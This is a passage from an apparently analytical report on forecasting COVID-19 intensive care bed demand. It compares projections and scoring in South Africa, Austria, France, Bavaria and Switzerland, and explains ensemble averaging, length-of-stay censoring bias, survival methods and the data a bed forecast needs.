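The researchers thought a combination of these explanations was likely but had too little evidence to separate their effects. They built differences in contacts into the model because these exist in every population. This was reasonable, but it does not show that voluntary caution mattered less. The same uncertainty remains in Sweden, where a model can reproduce the low numbers by assuming either more caution or fewer susceptible people.

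Some people who needed care never reached a hospital. The Western Cape had 3,694 more deaths than normal between 6 May and 7 July, but only 2,192 confirmed COVID-19 deaths by the end of that period. Harry Moultrie, who coordinated the consortium's work, told BusinessLIVE that the gap was probably made up of unreported COVID-19 deaths and deaths from other causes among people who got care too late or not at all. Hospital records include none of the unreported COVID-19 deaths, so they make the bed projection look less accurate than it was.

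### Separating need from use

The national figures allow a rough division of the error. In *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning* (2023), Meyer-Rath, Hounsell and colleagues compare the consortium's projections of May with its estimates of September. In May it projected a national peak of 24,150 to 31,656 ICU beds. In September it estimated that patients had used about 1,100 at the peak and would have needed more than 2,000. The error against occupancy is the product of two ratios:

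projected / used = (projected / needed) × (needed / used)

The lower projection was 22 times the number of beds used. Patients needed 1.8 times as many beds as were used, so the projection was still 12 times the number needed.

Two revised inputs explain almost all of a 12-fold difference in intensive care demand. In May the consortium expected 82% to 88% of the population to catch the virus in a single wave, and in September it estimated that about 25.5% had. Its estimate of the share of people with symptoms who became critically ill fell from around 1.3% to around 0.37%. The first change reduces projected demand by a factor of 3.3 and the second by 3.6.

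The second input, the lower share, may be an underestimate. The consortium estimated it by fitting the model to hospital admissions and deaths, so patients whom doctors kept out of intensive care may not have counted as critically ill. If so, the true need was above 2,000 and the May projection was less wrong than the factor of 12 suggests. Strict admission criteria can therefore increase the measured error in two ways, by lowering occupancy and by lowering the later estimate of need.

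Judging this model by its death projections would have been misleading. In May it projected 40,223 to 43,759 deaths by 1 October, close to the later estimate of about 36,000. But it overestimated infections more than threefold and underestimated the death rate per infection almost threefold, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. The overestimate of infections also raised the bed projection, where no other error offset it.

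These projections affected budgets. One cost estimate of about $2 billion included $426 million for 20,000 additional ICU beds. Meyer-Rath and colleagues say that planners often ignored the uncertainty ranges and ordered the exact quantities in the median projection. The government added about $1.5 billion to the health budget but could not open many of the ICU beds because it lacked trained staff.

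When ICU occupancy is lower than projected, other records can help explain why. The table lists the effect each kind of clinical decision would have, compared with a model in which every critically ill patient goes to intensive care.

| Decision | ICU beds | Ward beds | Deaths outside intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat patients with oxygen on a ward | Fewer, with some free | More | Little change if the treatment works |
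| Doctors judge that a frail patient would not benefit | Fewer, with some free | Somewhat more | More |
| Doctors turn patients away because the unit is full | All full | More | More |

If a new treatment lets doctors care for patients on a ward, demand for intensive care has fallen, and a projection that missed the treatment was wrong. A projection above the number of beds used may still have been right if the units were full. Sweden best fits the case of patients not admitted because of frailty, since its ICUs had free beds while many older patients died elsewhere. Fear of a shortage may still have made doctors stricter about admission, but we can't tell that from bed counts.

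A forecaster can predict occupancy well by fitting the admission rate to recent hospital data. Sjödin's team did this by assuming that only 15% of patients aged 80 and over would go to intensive care. This kind of forecast helps hospitals staff next week's beds, but it will be too low if hospitals open more beds and doctors start admitting patients they would have refused before. From September 2020 the South African consortium therefore published separate estimates of the beds patients would use and the beds they would need.

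## Austria and France: several models combined and scored week by week

From April 2020 the Austrian government received a new forecast of COVID-19 cases and hospital beds every week, and the forecasters checked their case forecasts against the actual numbers at the next meeting. They ran three models at three institutions and published the average. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* (Bicher, Zuba and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its record up to summer 2021. The forecasts covered at most three weeks, compared with several months for the Swedish and South African projections, so the forecasters found errors while they could still correct them.

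Bed forecasts were unusually important in Austria because, from summer 2020, the law let the government order people to stay at home only if health care capacity was in danger of running out. A commission advising the health minister judged that ICUs could cope as long as COVID-19 patients filled no more than 33% of all ICU beds. The forecasters' main task was to estimate how likely the share of beds filled by these patients was to exceed that threshold.

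### Three models and one bed forecast

The simplest epidemic model, from the Medical University of Vienna and the Complexity Science Hub, adds two effects of policy to the SIR equations. Distancing rules reduce everyone's contacts, while contact tracing and quarantine shorten the time in which infected people can pass on the virus. The researchers fitted the model separately to each period in which mobility data showed that behaviour had changed.

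The technical university TU Wien and the company dwh simulated every inhabitant of Austria, with contacts at home, at school, at work and in leisure time. They fitted the simulation to the previous 21 days of cases. Because the simulated population was so large, averaging eight runs was enough to bring the random error below 1%, but this excludes the much larger uncertainty about how people would behave.

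The Austrian National Public Health Institute supplied a time-series model. It removes weekday effects and outliers from the case counts, then estimates the current trend and extends it. The model also adjusts for immunity, the season, imported cases and restrictions. All three teams used the same official case data, so any fault in the data affected every model.

Each team forecast daily cases in the nine federal states for the next 8 to 14 days. A separate hospital model used the average of these forecasts to project ward and ICU bed occupancy for 21 days. In this model, a share of reported and forecast cases entered hospital after a delay and left according to recorded lengths of stay. The mean ICU stay was 13.4 days for patients admitted between January and May 2021. In each state, the forecasters scaled the admission share until the calculated occupancy matched the number of beds filled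 that day, much as the German online tool described earlier does.

### Letting managers choose the risk

The forecasters compared their earlier forecasts with the outcome for each day of the forecast period, and used the spread of the errors to set the intervals around the next forecast. For beds, the width of the interval also depended on how many patients were in hospital at the start, because small numbers fluctuate more in proportion.

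They published 68% and 95% intervals. A regional manager who reserved beds up to the upper limit of the 68% interval accepted a 16% risk of having too few on a given day. Reserving up to the upper limit of the 95% interval reduced that risk to 2.5%.

These risks are correct only if the next forecast error resembles the earlier ones. The errors in October 2020 were much larger, and the forecast intervals widened sharply only after the forecasters had added those errors to their record.

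### The Austrian record

In August 2020 the forecasts were repeatedly too low. Contact tracing showed that many of the extra cases were people returning from south-eastern Europe, and the government tightened the border rules at the end of the month. Bicher and colleagues see detecting such changes as the main benefit of short-term forecasts. When a forecast that extends the recent trend fails badly, something has probably changed, and the forecasters can look for the cause.

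The August errors did little harm to bed planning, because most of the new cases were in people under 40 and 1% or fewer needed intensive care. In September, hospital admissions also rose faster than projected. The share of cases entering intensive care had not changed within age groups, so the errors in the bed forecasts came from the case forecasts, one of which was 30% too low that month.

The forecasts were least accurate for the week to 25 October, when all three models failed to predict how fast cases would rise and the ICU forecast was also far too low. The forecasters then adjusted the models and predicted in their next forecast that COVID-19 patients would exceed the 33% threshold within two to three weeks. On 30 October they projected that the number of ICU patients would rise from 263 to 681 by 14 November, filling 34% of the country's 2,007 ICU beds. The health minister cited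 this forecast in parliament when calling for a second lockdown.

The actual number on 14 November was 585, so the forecast was 16% too high. A forecast of no change would have been 55% too low. The restrictions that began in early November can explain little of the gap, since people infected then typically reached intensive care around the middle of the month or later. The number of patients peaked at 709 on 25 November, so it reached the forecast level at most 11 days late. Bicher and colleagues describe the peak as very close to the 33% limit, but 709 is 35% of 2,007 beds, so whether Austria crossed the limit depends on which count of beds one uses.

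After this peak, forecast ICU occupancy fell faster than actual occupancy. Assuming too few long stays would have this effect. The case forecasts may also have contributed, because they overestimated how much the epidemic curve would flatten that winter.

In spring 2021 the models predicted the start of the third wave, because the forecasters knew that the more transmissible Alpha variant was taking over. The models missed the wave's peak. Cases fell in several regions without much stricter rules, probably because of the season, and the case forecast for the week from 30 March was off by 14%. The ICU forecasts were much more accurate than the case forecasts in this wave.

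Over the whole period, the median error in forecasts of total cases up to the next meeting, usually a week later, was 5.2%. At least a quarter of the errors were close to 10% or larger. For ICU beds, the paper plots the forecasts against the recorded numbers but gives no average error.

### Why beds can be easier to forecast than cases

Many of the patients who will be in intensive care next week are already there, and most of the others have already tested positive. A case forecast therefore affects the bed forecast only through patients who have not yet been reported as cases. The table shows how large that group is, assuming exponentially distributed stays with the Austrian mean of 13.4 days and, as in Berlin, six days from case report to ICU admission.

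| Forecast for | Share of ICU patients not yet reported as cases, steady admissions | Bed error if forecast cases are 30% too high | The same share, admissions doubling weekly | Bed error if forecast cases are 30% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days ahead | 7% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| 14 days ahead | 45% | 13% | 75% | 23% |
| 21 days ahead | 67% | 20% | 93% | 28% |

This fits the Austrian results. In the third wave, the case forecasts were wrong around the peak, when admissions were no longer growing quickly, and much of the error did not carry over into the bed forecast. In October 2020, more of it did because admissions were rising fast. Changes in testing can also change the case count without adding to the number of people in hospital.

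The delay is long enough that very simple methods can use it. In *Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy*, Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) predicted occupied beds in North West London with linear regression on lagged and smoothed counts. Ordinary health service teams can run this method.

Beds are not always easier to forecast, however, because a bed forecast also depends on correct estimates of the share of patients admitted and their length of stay. This is one reason England's early prediction intervals were less reliable for ICU beds than for new hospital patients.

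### The French ensemble and its early predictors

At the Institut Pasteur in Paris, Paireau, Cauchemez and their colleagues tried to get more warning by using data that change before hospital numbers do. They had begun the pandemic with a single transmission model fitted to hospital data. For the second wave they built an ensemble of statistical models, which *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes:

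- ARIMA time-series models, like those used in Chile.
- A generalized additive model, which lets each predictor have a curved effect instead of a straight-line one.
- A distributed lag model, which spreads the effect of a predictor over the following days.
- Boosted regression trees and a random forest, two machine-learning methods that combine many simple decision trees.

The candidate predictors included the share of tests that were positive, Google's data on people's movements, temperature and humidity. The team added predictors step by step and kept the influential ones. The final forecast was the unweighted average of the individual models' forecasts. Among the individual models, those with early predictors forecast best, but the average did better overall than any of them.

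The ensemble predicted ICU admissions and occupancy in each French region over the next 14 days. According to Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, it worked well over short periods but less well beyond the lag between its predictors and hospital admissions, which was typically two weeks at most. Movement data should give earlier warning than test results, since people change their habits before infections rise or fall, but such data missed part of the change in Philadelphia and probably in Sweden.

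### COVIDici at two weeks and four

Massey and colleagues ran the other regional system that forecast continuously in France in 2021. Their compartmental model, COVIDici, follows age groups through infection, vaccination and intensive care. It tracks how long each person has been infected or in hospital, so it does not need the assumption that patients leave at a constant rate. The team fitted it to ICU admissions and assumed that transmission would continue at its recent level.

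They later scored the forecasts they had issued each week from 30 January to 2 December 2021, for metropolitan France and its 13 regions. They compared these with a forecast of no change, a regression on the previous 21 days of ICU numbers, and an average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. French figures for intensive care include other critical care beds.

Two weeks ahead, COVIDici's median error was clearly smaller than that of the no-change forecast in only 4 of the 14 areas, and clearly larger than that of the ARIMA average in 5. Four weeks ahead, it beat at least one simple method in 7 areas, and no simple method beat it in any area. The researchers had expected the weaker result at two weeks because infections take nearly that long to show up in the hospital data they used to fit the model.

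COVIDici's four-week advantage is modest but probably real. It was compared with three other methods in 14 areas, which gives 42 comparisons. At the 90% level used here, about four of these would look significant by chance, roughly half in each direction. COVIDici was significantly better in ten and significantly worse in none. But these ten results are not independent, because surges in the French regions largely coincided and one of the 14 areas is the national total.

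The prediction intervals were far too narrow. They accounted for uncertainty about the model's expected number of patients but not for the variation of the actual number around it, and the share of actual values that fell inside them hardly rose as the stated probability increased. The point forecasts also missed badly at the peaks and troughs, and were more accurate when a wave was receding than when it was building. The ARIMA average had the same problem, and in early September 2021 its national four-week forecast was more than twice the actual number.

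Median errors only partly reflect these misses, because most weeks fall between peaks. Massey and colleagues therefore also scored forecasts of whether occupancy would exceed a given fraction of the 2020 peak. COVIDici predicted these overloads four weeks ahead better than the no-change forecast and the regression did. The regression had looked steady by ordinary measures of error, but its forecasts resembled the recorded curve shifted to a later date. A method that stays close to the latest count can have a good average score without warning hospitals of an overload.

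Some of COVIDici's overshoot at the peaks probably reflects new restrictions, since its forecasts assumed unchanged transmission, but nobody can measure how much.

### Bavaria's districts and Switzerland's hospitals

Regional managers in Bavaria needed forecasts for much smaller areas. Heins, Schoenfelder and colleagues, in *A Scalable Forecasting Framework to Predict COVID-19 Hospital Bed Occupancy*, describe a simulation that the state health ministry used from May 2020 to March 2021. Twice a week, it forecast how many ward and ICU beds COVID-19 patients would occupy over the next seven days, both statewide and in each of 26 ambulance districts. The researchers ran it 5,000 times for each of three scenarios, in which cases fell, stayed level or rose. The simulation did not predict the course of the epidemic itself.

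Their prediction interval ran from near the bottom of the falling scenario to near the top of the rising one. It contained 95.2% of the outcomes for the state's ICUs up to January 2021, but because it combined three scenarios, it had no stated probability to compare with this figure. The average error, which is more informative, was 30% to 40% smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the latest count.

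The districts were harder to forecast. On average, their intervals contained only 58% of ICU outcomes in June 2020, when there were so few patients that some intervals were less than one bed wide. The researchers then set a minimum width, and coverage reached 97% in September but fell to 78% in November, during the second wave.

At the start of that wave, the rising scenario was closest to the truth. One reason may be how the researchers estimated admissions. Hospitals did not give them admission figures for the state or the districts, so the researchers divided the number of occupied beds by the mean stay. This calculation uses Little's law, which holds only when admissions are steady. If the mean stay is 10 days and admissions double every week, it gives half the true number.

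In Switzerland, Zhao, Tepekule and colleagues built an online platform in spring 2020 that forecast ICU occupancy in individual hospitals three or four days ahead. They ran two SEIR models for each canton and assigned the projected patients to hospitals based on travel time and the number of ICU beds. In a test from around the beginning of May, the two models' four-day forecasts of ICU patients were 17% and 14% too low, although both predicted deaths to within about 2%.

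These are large errors for so short a period, since most of the patients were already in intensive care. Zhao and colleagues suspected that their estimate of length of stay was the cause. They had calculated it from patients who had left intensive care or died, while 31.5% of the patients in their registry were still there and probably had longer stays. The team also fitted the less accurate model only to deaths, so its starting number of ICU patients could already be wrong. The test covered a single date and does not show how the platform performed while cases were rising.

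### What averaging can remove

If several models have errors of the same typical size σ, no shared bias, and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two models, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where n is the number of models. The table gives this as a percentage of one model's error.

| Number of models | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
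| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 87% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% | 91% |

Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that differ between models, but not the errors they share. The forecasts from Austria's three models were usually closer to each other than to the outcome, so their average could improve only slightly on a typical model. In Chile, by contrast, the combined forecast did best when the compartmental model erred in the opposite direction from the others.

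The formula also suggests why combining a few models gives most of the benefit. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of combinations of models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from independent teams, using a year of forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Britain and France. Accuracy improved most as the number of models rose from two to four, then levelled off or improved slowly. Mixing different types of model brought no clear gain. These forecasts were for cases and deaths, not hospital beds, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

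Favouring the models that had recently scored best improved the forecasts very little. Becker and colleagues found no consistent gain from keeping only the best models of the previous four weeks, whether or not they also gave the better ones more weight. In Austria, weighting the models by their errors over the last three weeks lowered the median case error from 5.2% to 5.0%. It halved the error in one calm week in January 2021, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but in the bad September week the error was about 30% with any weights, because all the models predicted too few cases.

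*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* likewise reports that a model's recent rank did not reliably predict its later rank. A model that projects continued growth scores well while cases rise but badly at the peak, so its high score becomes misleading as the peak approaches. The Australian team kept weighting the models equally. When reported cases differed from a forecast, the team counted the forecast as a success if the difference matched the likely effect of a policy that the forecast had influenced. This is fair in principle, but it lets forecasters decide which of their own errors to excuse.

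More recent forecasts of hospital admissions had the same difficulty at turning points. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) scored the 14-day forecasts that the UK Health Security Agency sent to the NHS. These forecasts predicted new hospital patients with influenza or COVID-19, not occupied beds, so they do not test assumptions about length of stay.

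For influenza, which rose to a sharp peak in late December, the combined forecast scored 58% better than the individual models on average. For COVID-19, which changed little that winter, the combined forecast and the average model scored within 2% of each other. Averaging thus helped most when the models disagreed. Around the influenza peak, models that forecast roughly level numbers improved the combinations. A model that extended exponential growth made them worse, though it did reasonably well in the weeks before and after the peak.

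Even the combined forecasts often got the direction wrong. Kennedy and colleagues classed a change of at least 20% over two weeks as a rise or fall and anything smaller as stable. The most likely direction in the national forecast was correct 63% of the time for influenza and 56% for COVID-19. In local health areas the figures were 51% and 35%, while random guessing among the three outcomes would be right 33% of the time. An admissions forecast that misses a turn does less harm to bed planning for the next week, because most of that week's patients are already in hospital or about to arrive. This no longer helps after a month, and *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* notes that accuracy generally falls rapidly beyond that point.

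## What data a bed forecast needs

Several forecasters, including those in Chile and Bavaria, worked without admission figures that hospitals already held. Most of what a forecaster needs would fit in one short record per patient. Garcia-Vicuña and colleagues' method uses the dates when each patient entered the ward, entered the ICU, left the ICU and left the hospital. Those four dates and the patient's age supply the first five rows of this table.

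| Data | What they fix in the model |
|---|---|
| Dated ICU admissions | The number of new patients a day and its growth rate |
| Dated ICU discharges and deaths | The length of stay, for survivors and for patients who die |
| Transfers between ward and ICU | The share of ward patients who need intensive care, the delay before it, and the ward beds needed afterwards |
| Current occupancy | The starting point of the forecast |
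| Patients' ages | Admission shares and stays, as the mix of patients changes |
| Staffed beds | The capacity to compare with demand |
| Beds used by other patients | How much of that capacity is free |

Daily totals cannot fully replace records that link each patient's admission and discharge dates. Over a long period, dividing total bed-days by total admissions gives the average stay, but it doesn't show how many patients stay for 40 days.

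Hospital managers supply the counts of staffed beds and of beds occupied by patients without COVID-19. Both counts change during a surge as managers cancel operations and assign more patients to each nurse, so a forecaster needs current counts and the number of patients per nurse used to calculate the staffed beds.

### Transfers between wards and intensive care

Most patients who need intensive care also spend time on a ward. *Importance of patient bed pathways and length of stay differences* (Leclerc, Fuller and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of calculating bed demand at University College Hospital in London. One followed each patient's sequence of beds, and the other gave each patient a single type of bed and the average stay for that type. The hospital's 168 patients had 201 separate stays on wards and in critical care, so the simpler method left out about one stay in six. The simpler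 method put the peak at 11 critical care patients and the sequence method put it at 13, while the actual peak was 16. These results don't test how well either method forecasts, because the stays came from the same patients whose beds were being predicted.

Survivors also need a ward bed after intensive care. In England they spent almost 12 more days on a ward in the first wave and 6.5 in the second, according to Overton and colleagues.

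### Late reports and different definitions

Hospitals report some admissions late, so the newest counts are too low. Suppose hospitals admitted 40, 45 and 50 patients on the last three days, and they report 60% of admissions on the same day, 85% by the next day and all by the day after. The forecaster sees 40, 38 and 30, so a growing epidemic appears to be shrinking. Forecasters can correct this by dividing each count by the share usually reported by then, provided hospitals are reporting at their usual speed. Discarding the latest days, as the London School team did, avoids that assumption but loses the newest evidence about growth.

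*An statistical analysis of COVID-19 intensive care unit bed occupancy data* (Diz-Rosales, Lombardía and Morales, 2024) mentions changes in registration criteria. In Castilla y León, the Spanish region it covers, records of beds filled by COVID-19 patients began on 7 October 2020, too late to show the first wave. Occupancy rates fluctuated more sharply in health areas with few residents.

If the patients missing from a dataset resemble those recorded, the gaps distort a count of patients more than an average length of stay. By late May 2020, England's patient-level system held only about one in six of the country's hospital deaths, so it was too incomplete for counting patients but could still provide lengths of stay. Vekaria, Overton and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, warn that the gaps differed between hospital trusts, which could bias the length-of-stay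 estimates too.

Another problem is that data sources define critical care beds differently. Leclerc and colleagues applied average lengths of stay from a national study to all of England and used their sequence model to estimate a peak of 4,530 critical care patients. The government's figures showed a peak of 2,881. The national study counted high dependency beds as critical care, while the government counted only beds capable of mechanical ventilation. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, because the official count that included high dependency beds peaked at about 3,100.

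Differences in length of stay probably explain more. To match the recorded occupancy, the researchers had to assume average critical care stays of 8.1 days in the South East and 12.6 days in London. Their weighted average for England was 9.3 days, compared with 12.6 in the national study. A hospital that uses its country's average length of stay can therefore be wrong by several days.

### Why finished stays are too short

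A stay is censored if the patient is still in the bed when researchers analyse the data, because they know only how long the stay has lasted so far. Early in a surge most stays are censored, and the finished ones are mostly short.

Suppose a new unit admits two patients a day, one who stays 4 days and one who stays 20, so the true average stay is 12 days. By day 10, six short-stay patients and no long-stay patients have left, so the average completed stay is 4 days. By day 30, 26 short stays and 10 long ones have finished, and the average is 8.4 days, well below 12.

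Growth makes the bias worse because it fills the records with recent patients. If admissions grow at the daily rate r and stays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, a finished stay of x days must have begun at least x days ago, when admissions were lower by the factor e^(−rx). The average finished stay is then

m/(1 + rm)

A true mean of 14.5 days looks like 6.0 days if admissions double every week and 3.3 days if they double every three days.

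A larger sample does not help when most of the patients' stays are unfinished. *Biased and unbiased estimation of the average length of stay* cites a Chinese study of 1,099 hospital patients, of whom 1,029 were still in hospital when it ended. The paper also traces the eight-day ICU stay in IHME's first model and in Penn's projections to a single early study, where it was the median for 51 ICU patients in Wuhan who had all died or left hospital by 31 January 2020.

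In the same paper, a French and Chinese team measured the bias using data from 59 patients in one Wuhan ICU. They followed the patients for 99 days, until only one was still in intensive care, and then calculated what a forecaster would have found earlier.

| Time since first admission | Patients who had left | Average of finished stays | Estimate including unfinished stays | 95% interval of that estimate |
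|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 11 | 10.0 days | 18.0 days | 12.2 to 27.0 |
| Two months | 38 | 13.0 days | 23.1 days | 18.1 to 29.7 |
| End of follow-up | 58 | 20.2 days | 21.1 days | 17.5 to 25.3 |

After two months, the average length of completed stays was 38% below the final estimate, while the estimate that included unfinished stays was 9% above it. Nine of the first ten patients to leave had stayed less than 15 days, and eight of the last ten had stayed more than 30. The true average in this unit was unusually long, so other hospitals should apply the method to their own data rather than reuse the 21-day figure.

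### How survival methods use unfinished stays

Survival methods, which researchers originally developed to study how long patients live, treat an unfinished stay as evidence that the full stay is longer than the time so far. The Wuhan team's calculation works like this:

1. Choose a family of curves for the length of stay. The team used the gamma distribution, which can have a long tail.
2. For each patient who has left, calculate how probable a stay of that length is under a particular curve.
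3. For each patient still in the unit, calculate the probability of staying longer than the time so far.
4. Multiply all these probabilities together, and adjust the curve until the product is as large as possible.
5. Use the mean of that curve as the average stay.

With an exponential distribution, these steps reduce to dividing the total days that patients have spent in the unit, including unfinished stays, by the number of patients who have left. On day 10 in the example above, the patients have spent a total of 75 days in the unit and six have left, which gives 12.5 days. That is close to the true 12, though partly by luck, because the stays in the example are not exponential.

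The Kaplan–Meier method estimates length of stay without assuming a curve. For each length of stay, it calculates the share of patients who leave at that point among those who have been in the unit that long. In the example, 12 patients have reached four days and six of them left then, so half of all patients stay longer. But nobody has yet been in the unit for more than nine days, so the method cannot show how much longer they stay. Early in a surge, any estimate of the mean stay therefore depends on what is assumed about the longest stays.

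Vekaria and colleagues also tested a method that uses only finished stays but corrects for the long ones that could not yet have finished. This is useful when a blank discharge date might mean that the patient is still in the bed or that nobody filled it in. On English national data up to late May 2020, the method gave an average ICU stay of 13.4 days, compared with 12.4 days from a method that included unfinished stays. A third method, applied to records from Manchester hospitals, gave 18.9 days, so the choice of data probably mattered more than the choice of method.

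A stay can also end in discharge or death, and *Concurrent analysis of hospital stay durations and mortality* shows how much the handling of discharges can change survival estimates. At a German university hospital, a method that treated discharged patients as if researchers had lost track of them estimated 30-day survival at 72%, while a multistate model, which counts discharge as a separate outcome, estimated it at 91%. Hazard, Kaier and colleagues (2020), in *Joint analysis of duration of ventilation, length of intensive care, and mortality*, recommend multistate models for intensive care because a patient can also have more than one period of treatment there.

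Current ward patients also complicate the forecast, because some of them will need intensive care later. In simulations by Garcia-Vicuña and colleagues, leaving these patients out of the calculation made the ICU forecast too high. Patients who needed intensive care entered it after about four days on the ward, while the others took more than nine days to leave hospital, so ICU patients were overrepresented among those whose route through the hospital was already known. Assuming no current ward patient would need intensive care made the forecast too low.

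The best methods in the simulation gave each ward patient a probability of needing intensive care that depended on how long they had already been on the ward. With the simulation's values, that probability is 8.8% at admission, 4.0% after five days and 1.6% after ten. Thirty days before a peak of about 176 ICU beds, forecasts using these methods were within about 12 beds, on average, of forecasts using the true values. Every method used the correct number of future arrivals, which real forecasters don't know in advance.

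### How stays differed by country, outcome and period

The early literature is a poor source of data on how long patients stayed in ICUs. *COVID-19 length of hospital stay* reviewed 52 studies published up to 12 April 2020. The few that reported ICU stays rarely defined an ICU. Their combined median stay was eight days in China and seven elsewhere. Total hospital stays differed much more, at 14 days in China and five elsewhere, perhaps because hospitals used different criteria for admission and discharge.

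The review classed 15 studies as having complete follow-up. In China, these studies reported slightly shorter hospital stays than the others, even though censoring should have made the others' stays look shorter. This is probably because some of the 15 enrolled only patients who had already left hospital or died, which excluded unfinished stays.

In the review, patients who died had shorter total hospital stays than survivors, but the difference was smaller for intensive care stays. Larger sets of records show that either group can have the longer stay. The Brazilian figures in the table come from *A retrospective cohort study of 238,000 COVID-19 hospitalizations and deaths in Brazil*, which includes 55,563 ICU admissions. The Galician figures come from *Estimating lengths-of-stay of hospitalised COVID-19 patients using a non-parametric model* (López-Cheda, Jácome and colleagues, 2021).

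| Patients | ICU stay, survivors | ICU stay, patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| England, first wave (mean) | 15.9 days | 11.8 days |
| England, second wave (mean) | 8.6 days | 15.3 days |
| Brazil (mean) | 10.7 days | 12.8 days |
| Galicia, spring 2020 (median) | 14 days | 15 days |

The reviews found no clear trend in the length of hospital stays within the first months of the pandemic. *A look back at the first wave of COVID-19 in China* gives average stays for severely ill patients of 16.8, 19.3 and 17.8 days in studies that began in December, January and February, with wide, overlapping intervals. The large change in England came later, between the first and second waves, so forecasters should re-estimate the length of stay as each wave develops.

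Age also matters, but older patients do not always stay longer. Henzi, Kleger and colleagues (2021) found in *Probabilistic analysis of COVID-19 patients' individual length of stay* that Swiss ICU patients under 40 and over 80 had much shorter stays than those aged 40 to 80, although both groups were small.

López-Cheda and colleagues tested how much age and sex affect a bed forecast, using records of 2,453 hospital patients in Galicia, in north-west Spain. They simulated outbreaks of 1,000 infected people twice, once with average lengths of stay and admission probabilities for everyone and once with values that depended on age and sex. Both versions gave similar numbers of ICU patients for the first month, but after that the version with averages was too low, while the other stayed closer to the recorded numbers. With averages, 11 ICU beds seemed to be enough, but in the more detailed version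 demand exceeded 11 beds on 18 days, and the hospital needed 12.

An error of one bed in 12 is modest, but the researchers could not reliably calculate its uncertainty. The error could grow if the age mix changed during the forecast period, as it did in Berlin in summer 2020.

### When only occupancy is public

The daily change in occupied beds equals admissions minus departures, so it does not reveal either number. A forecaster who knows the mean stay m can estimate admissions. If patients leave at a constant rate,

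admissions per day = daily change in occupancy + occupancy/m

Estimating admissions from the number of occupied beds requires the mean length of stay. If a region has 100 intensive care patients and the total is rising by 10 a day, a mean stay of 10 days implies that 10 patients leave each day and 20 are admitted. With a mean stay of 20 days, only 5 leave each day, so 15 are admitted.

Rave and Kauermann (2025) also estimate length of stay from occupancy data in *Deriving Duration Time from Occupancy Data*. They used daily counts of COVID-19 patients in the ICUs of 400 German districts from August to December 2021. Their method relies on the size of the random fluctuations in these counts. If arrivals and departures are independent and each follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, their difference follows a Skellam distribution. The mean of this distribution is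 the arrival rate minus the departure rate, and its variance is the sum of the two rates.

Suppose a district has about 10 ICU patients, and the daily change in that number averages zero with a variance of 2. Arrivals and departures must then each average one a day, so by Little's law the mean stay is 10 days. If the variance is 4 instead, arrivals and departures each average two a day, and the mean stay is five days.

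The full method also uses the timing of arrivals. It sets expected departures on day t to

R(t) = w₁I(t−1) + w₂I(t−2) + … + w₃₀I(t−30)

where I is the number of arrivals on each earlier day and each w is the share of patients who leave after that many days. The shares must add up to 1. The computer starts with rough values and simulates arrivals and departures whose difference matches the recorded change in every district. It then re-estimates the shares from the simulated numbers, along with the effects of local infection rates, weekday, place and date on arrivals. It repeats these steps several hundred times.

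Rave and Kauermann estimate that 13% of patients left after one day, half by day 6, 80% by day 17 and 90% by day 22. These percentages imply a mean stay of roughly nine or ten days, similar to the 10.6 days in England's second wave.

The method's main weakness is that it tends to spread departures too evenly over the 30 days. To correct this, the researchers simulate data with a known pattern of stays, measure how much the method distorts it, and reverse the distortion. They acknowledge that some bias may remain, which would make the average stay look too long. The 30-day limit makes the average look too short, because it excludes the longest stays.

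Transfers can also distort the estimates. A patient who moves to another district counts as a departure in one place and an arrival in the other, so one long stay can look like two short ones. German states published their admissions from 2021, which allowed a partial check. The estimates were too low for Berlin and too high for the surrounding state of Brandenburg, and the researchers suspect that Berlin's hospitals took patients from Brandenburg. The method also cannot separate deaths from discharges. It is useful for reconstructing missing data, but dates for each patient are better if a hospital has them.

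### Data requirements by type of forecast

If stays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 14.5 days, 38% of today's ICU patients will still be in intensive care in two weeks, 23% in three weeks and almost none in three months. Records of current patients are therefore most useful to a single hospital planning two weeks ahead. The Swiss model by Henzi and colleagues uses a patient's age, sex, severity score and nursing needs in the first 24 hours to estimate the probability that the patient will still be in the bed after a given number of days. A manager can combine these probabilities to estimate, for example, the chance that two beds will be free in five days. However, the predictions scored only 7% better than predictions that gave every patient the same distribution of stays, so a hospital without severity scores can still make a useful forecast.

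A national forecast depends more on recent infections, and a scenario of several months depends mainly on assumptions about future transmission.

| Data | Hospital forecast, two weeks | National forecast, three weeks | Scenario, several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU admissions | Daily, from the hospital's own records | Daily by region, corrected for late reports | Past admissions, to fit the epidemic model |
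| Discharges and deaths | Dates for each patient, with unfinished stays included | Linked dates from a representative sample, updated during each wave | Mean stay, with a range for changes in treatment |
| Transfers | Between ward and ICU, and to and from other hospitals | Share of hospital patients entering intensive care, by age | Share of infections leading to intensive care, by age |
| Current occupancy | Today's patients and how long each has stayed | Today's count in each region | A check on the starting point |
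| Age | Age of each current patient | Ages of recent cases and admissions | Age structure of the population and contacts between age groups |
| Infections | Recent local cases, mainly for the second week | Recent cases by age, with testing rates | Estimated total infections and immunity |
| Behaviour and policy | Changes already under way | Recent and announced changes | Several explicit assumptions, including voluntary caution |
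| Staffed beds | Beds with nurses available on each shift | Regional totals under one definition | Normal and surge capacity, and the time needed to expand |
| Other patients | Current patients, planned operations and usual emergencies | Current regional totals | A range, with and without cancelled operations |
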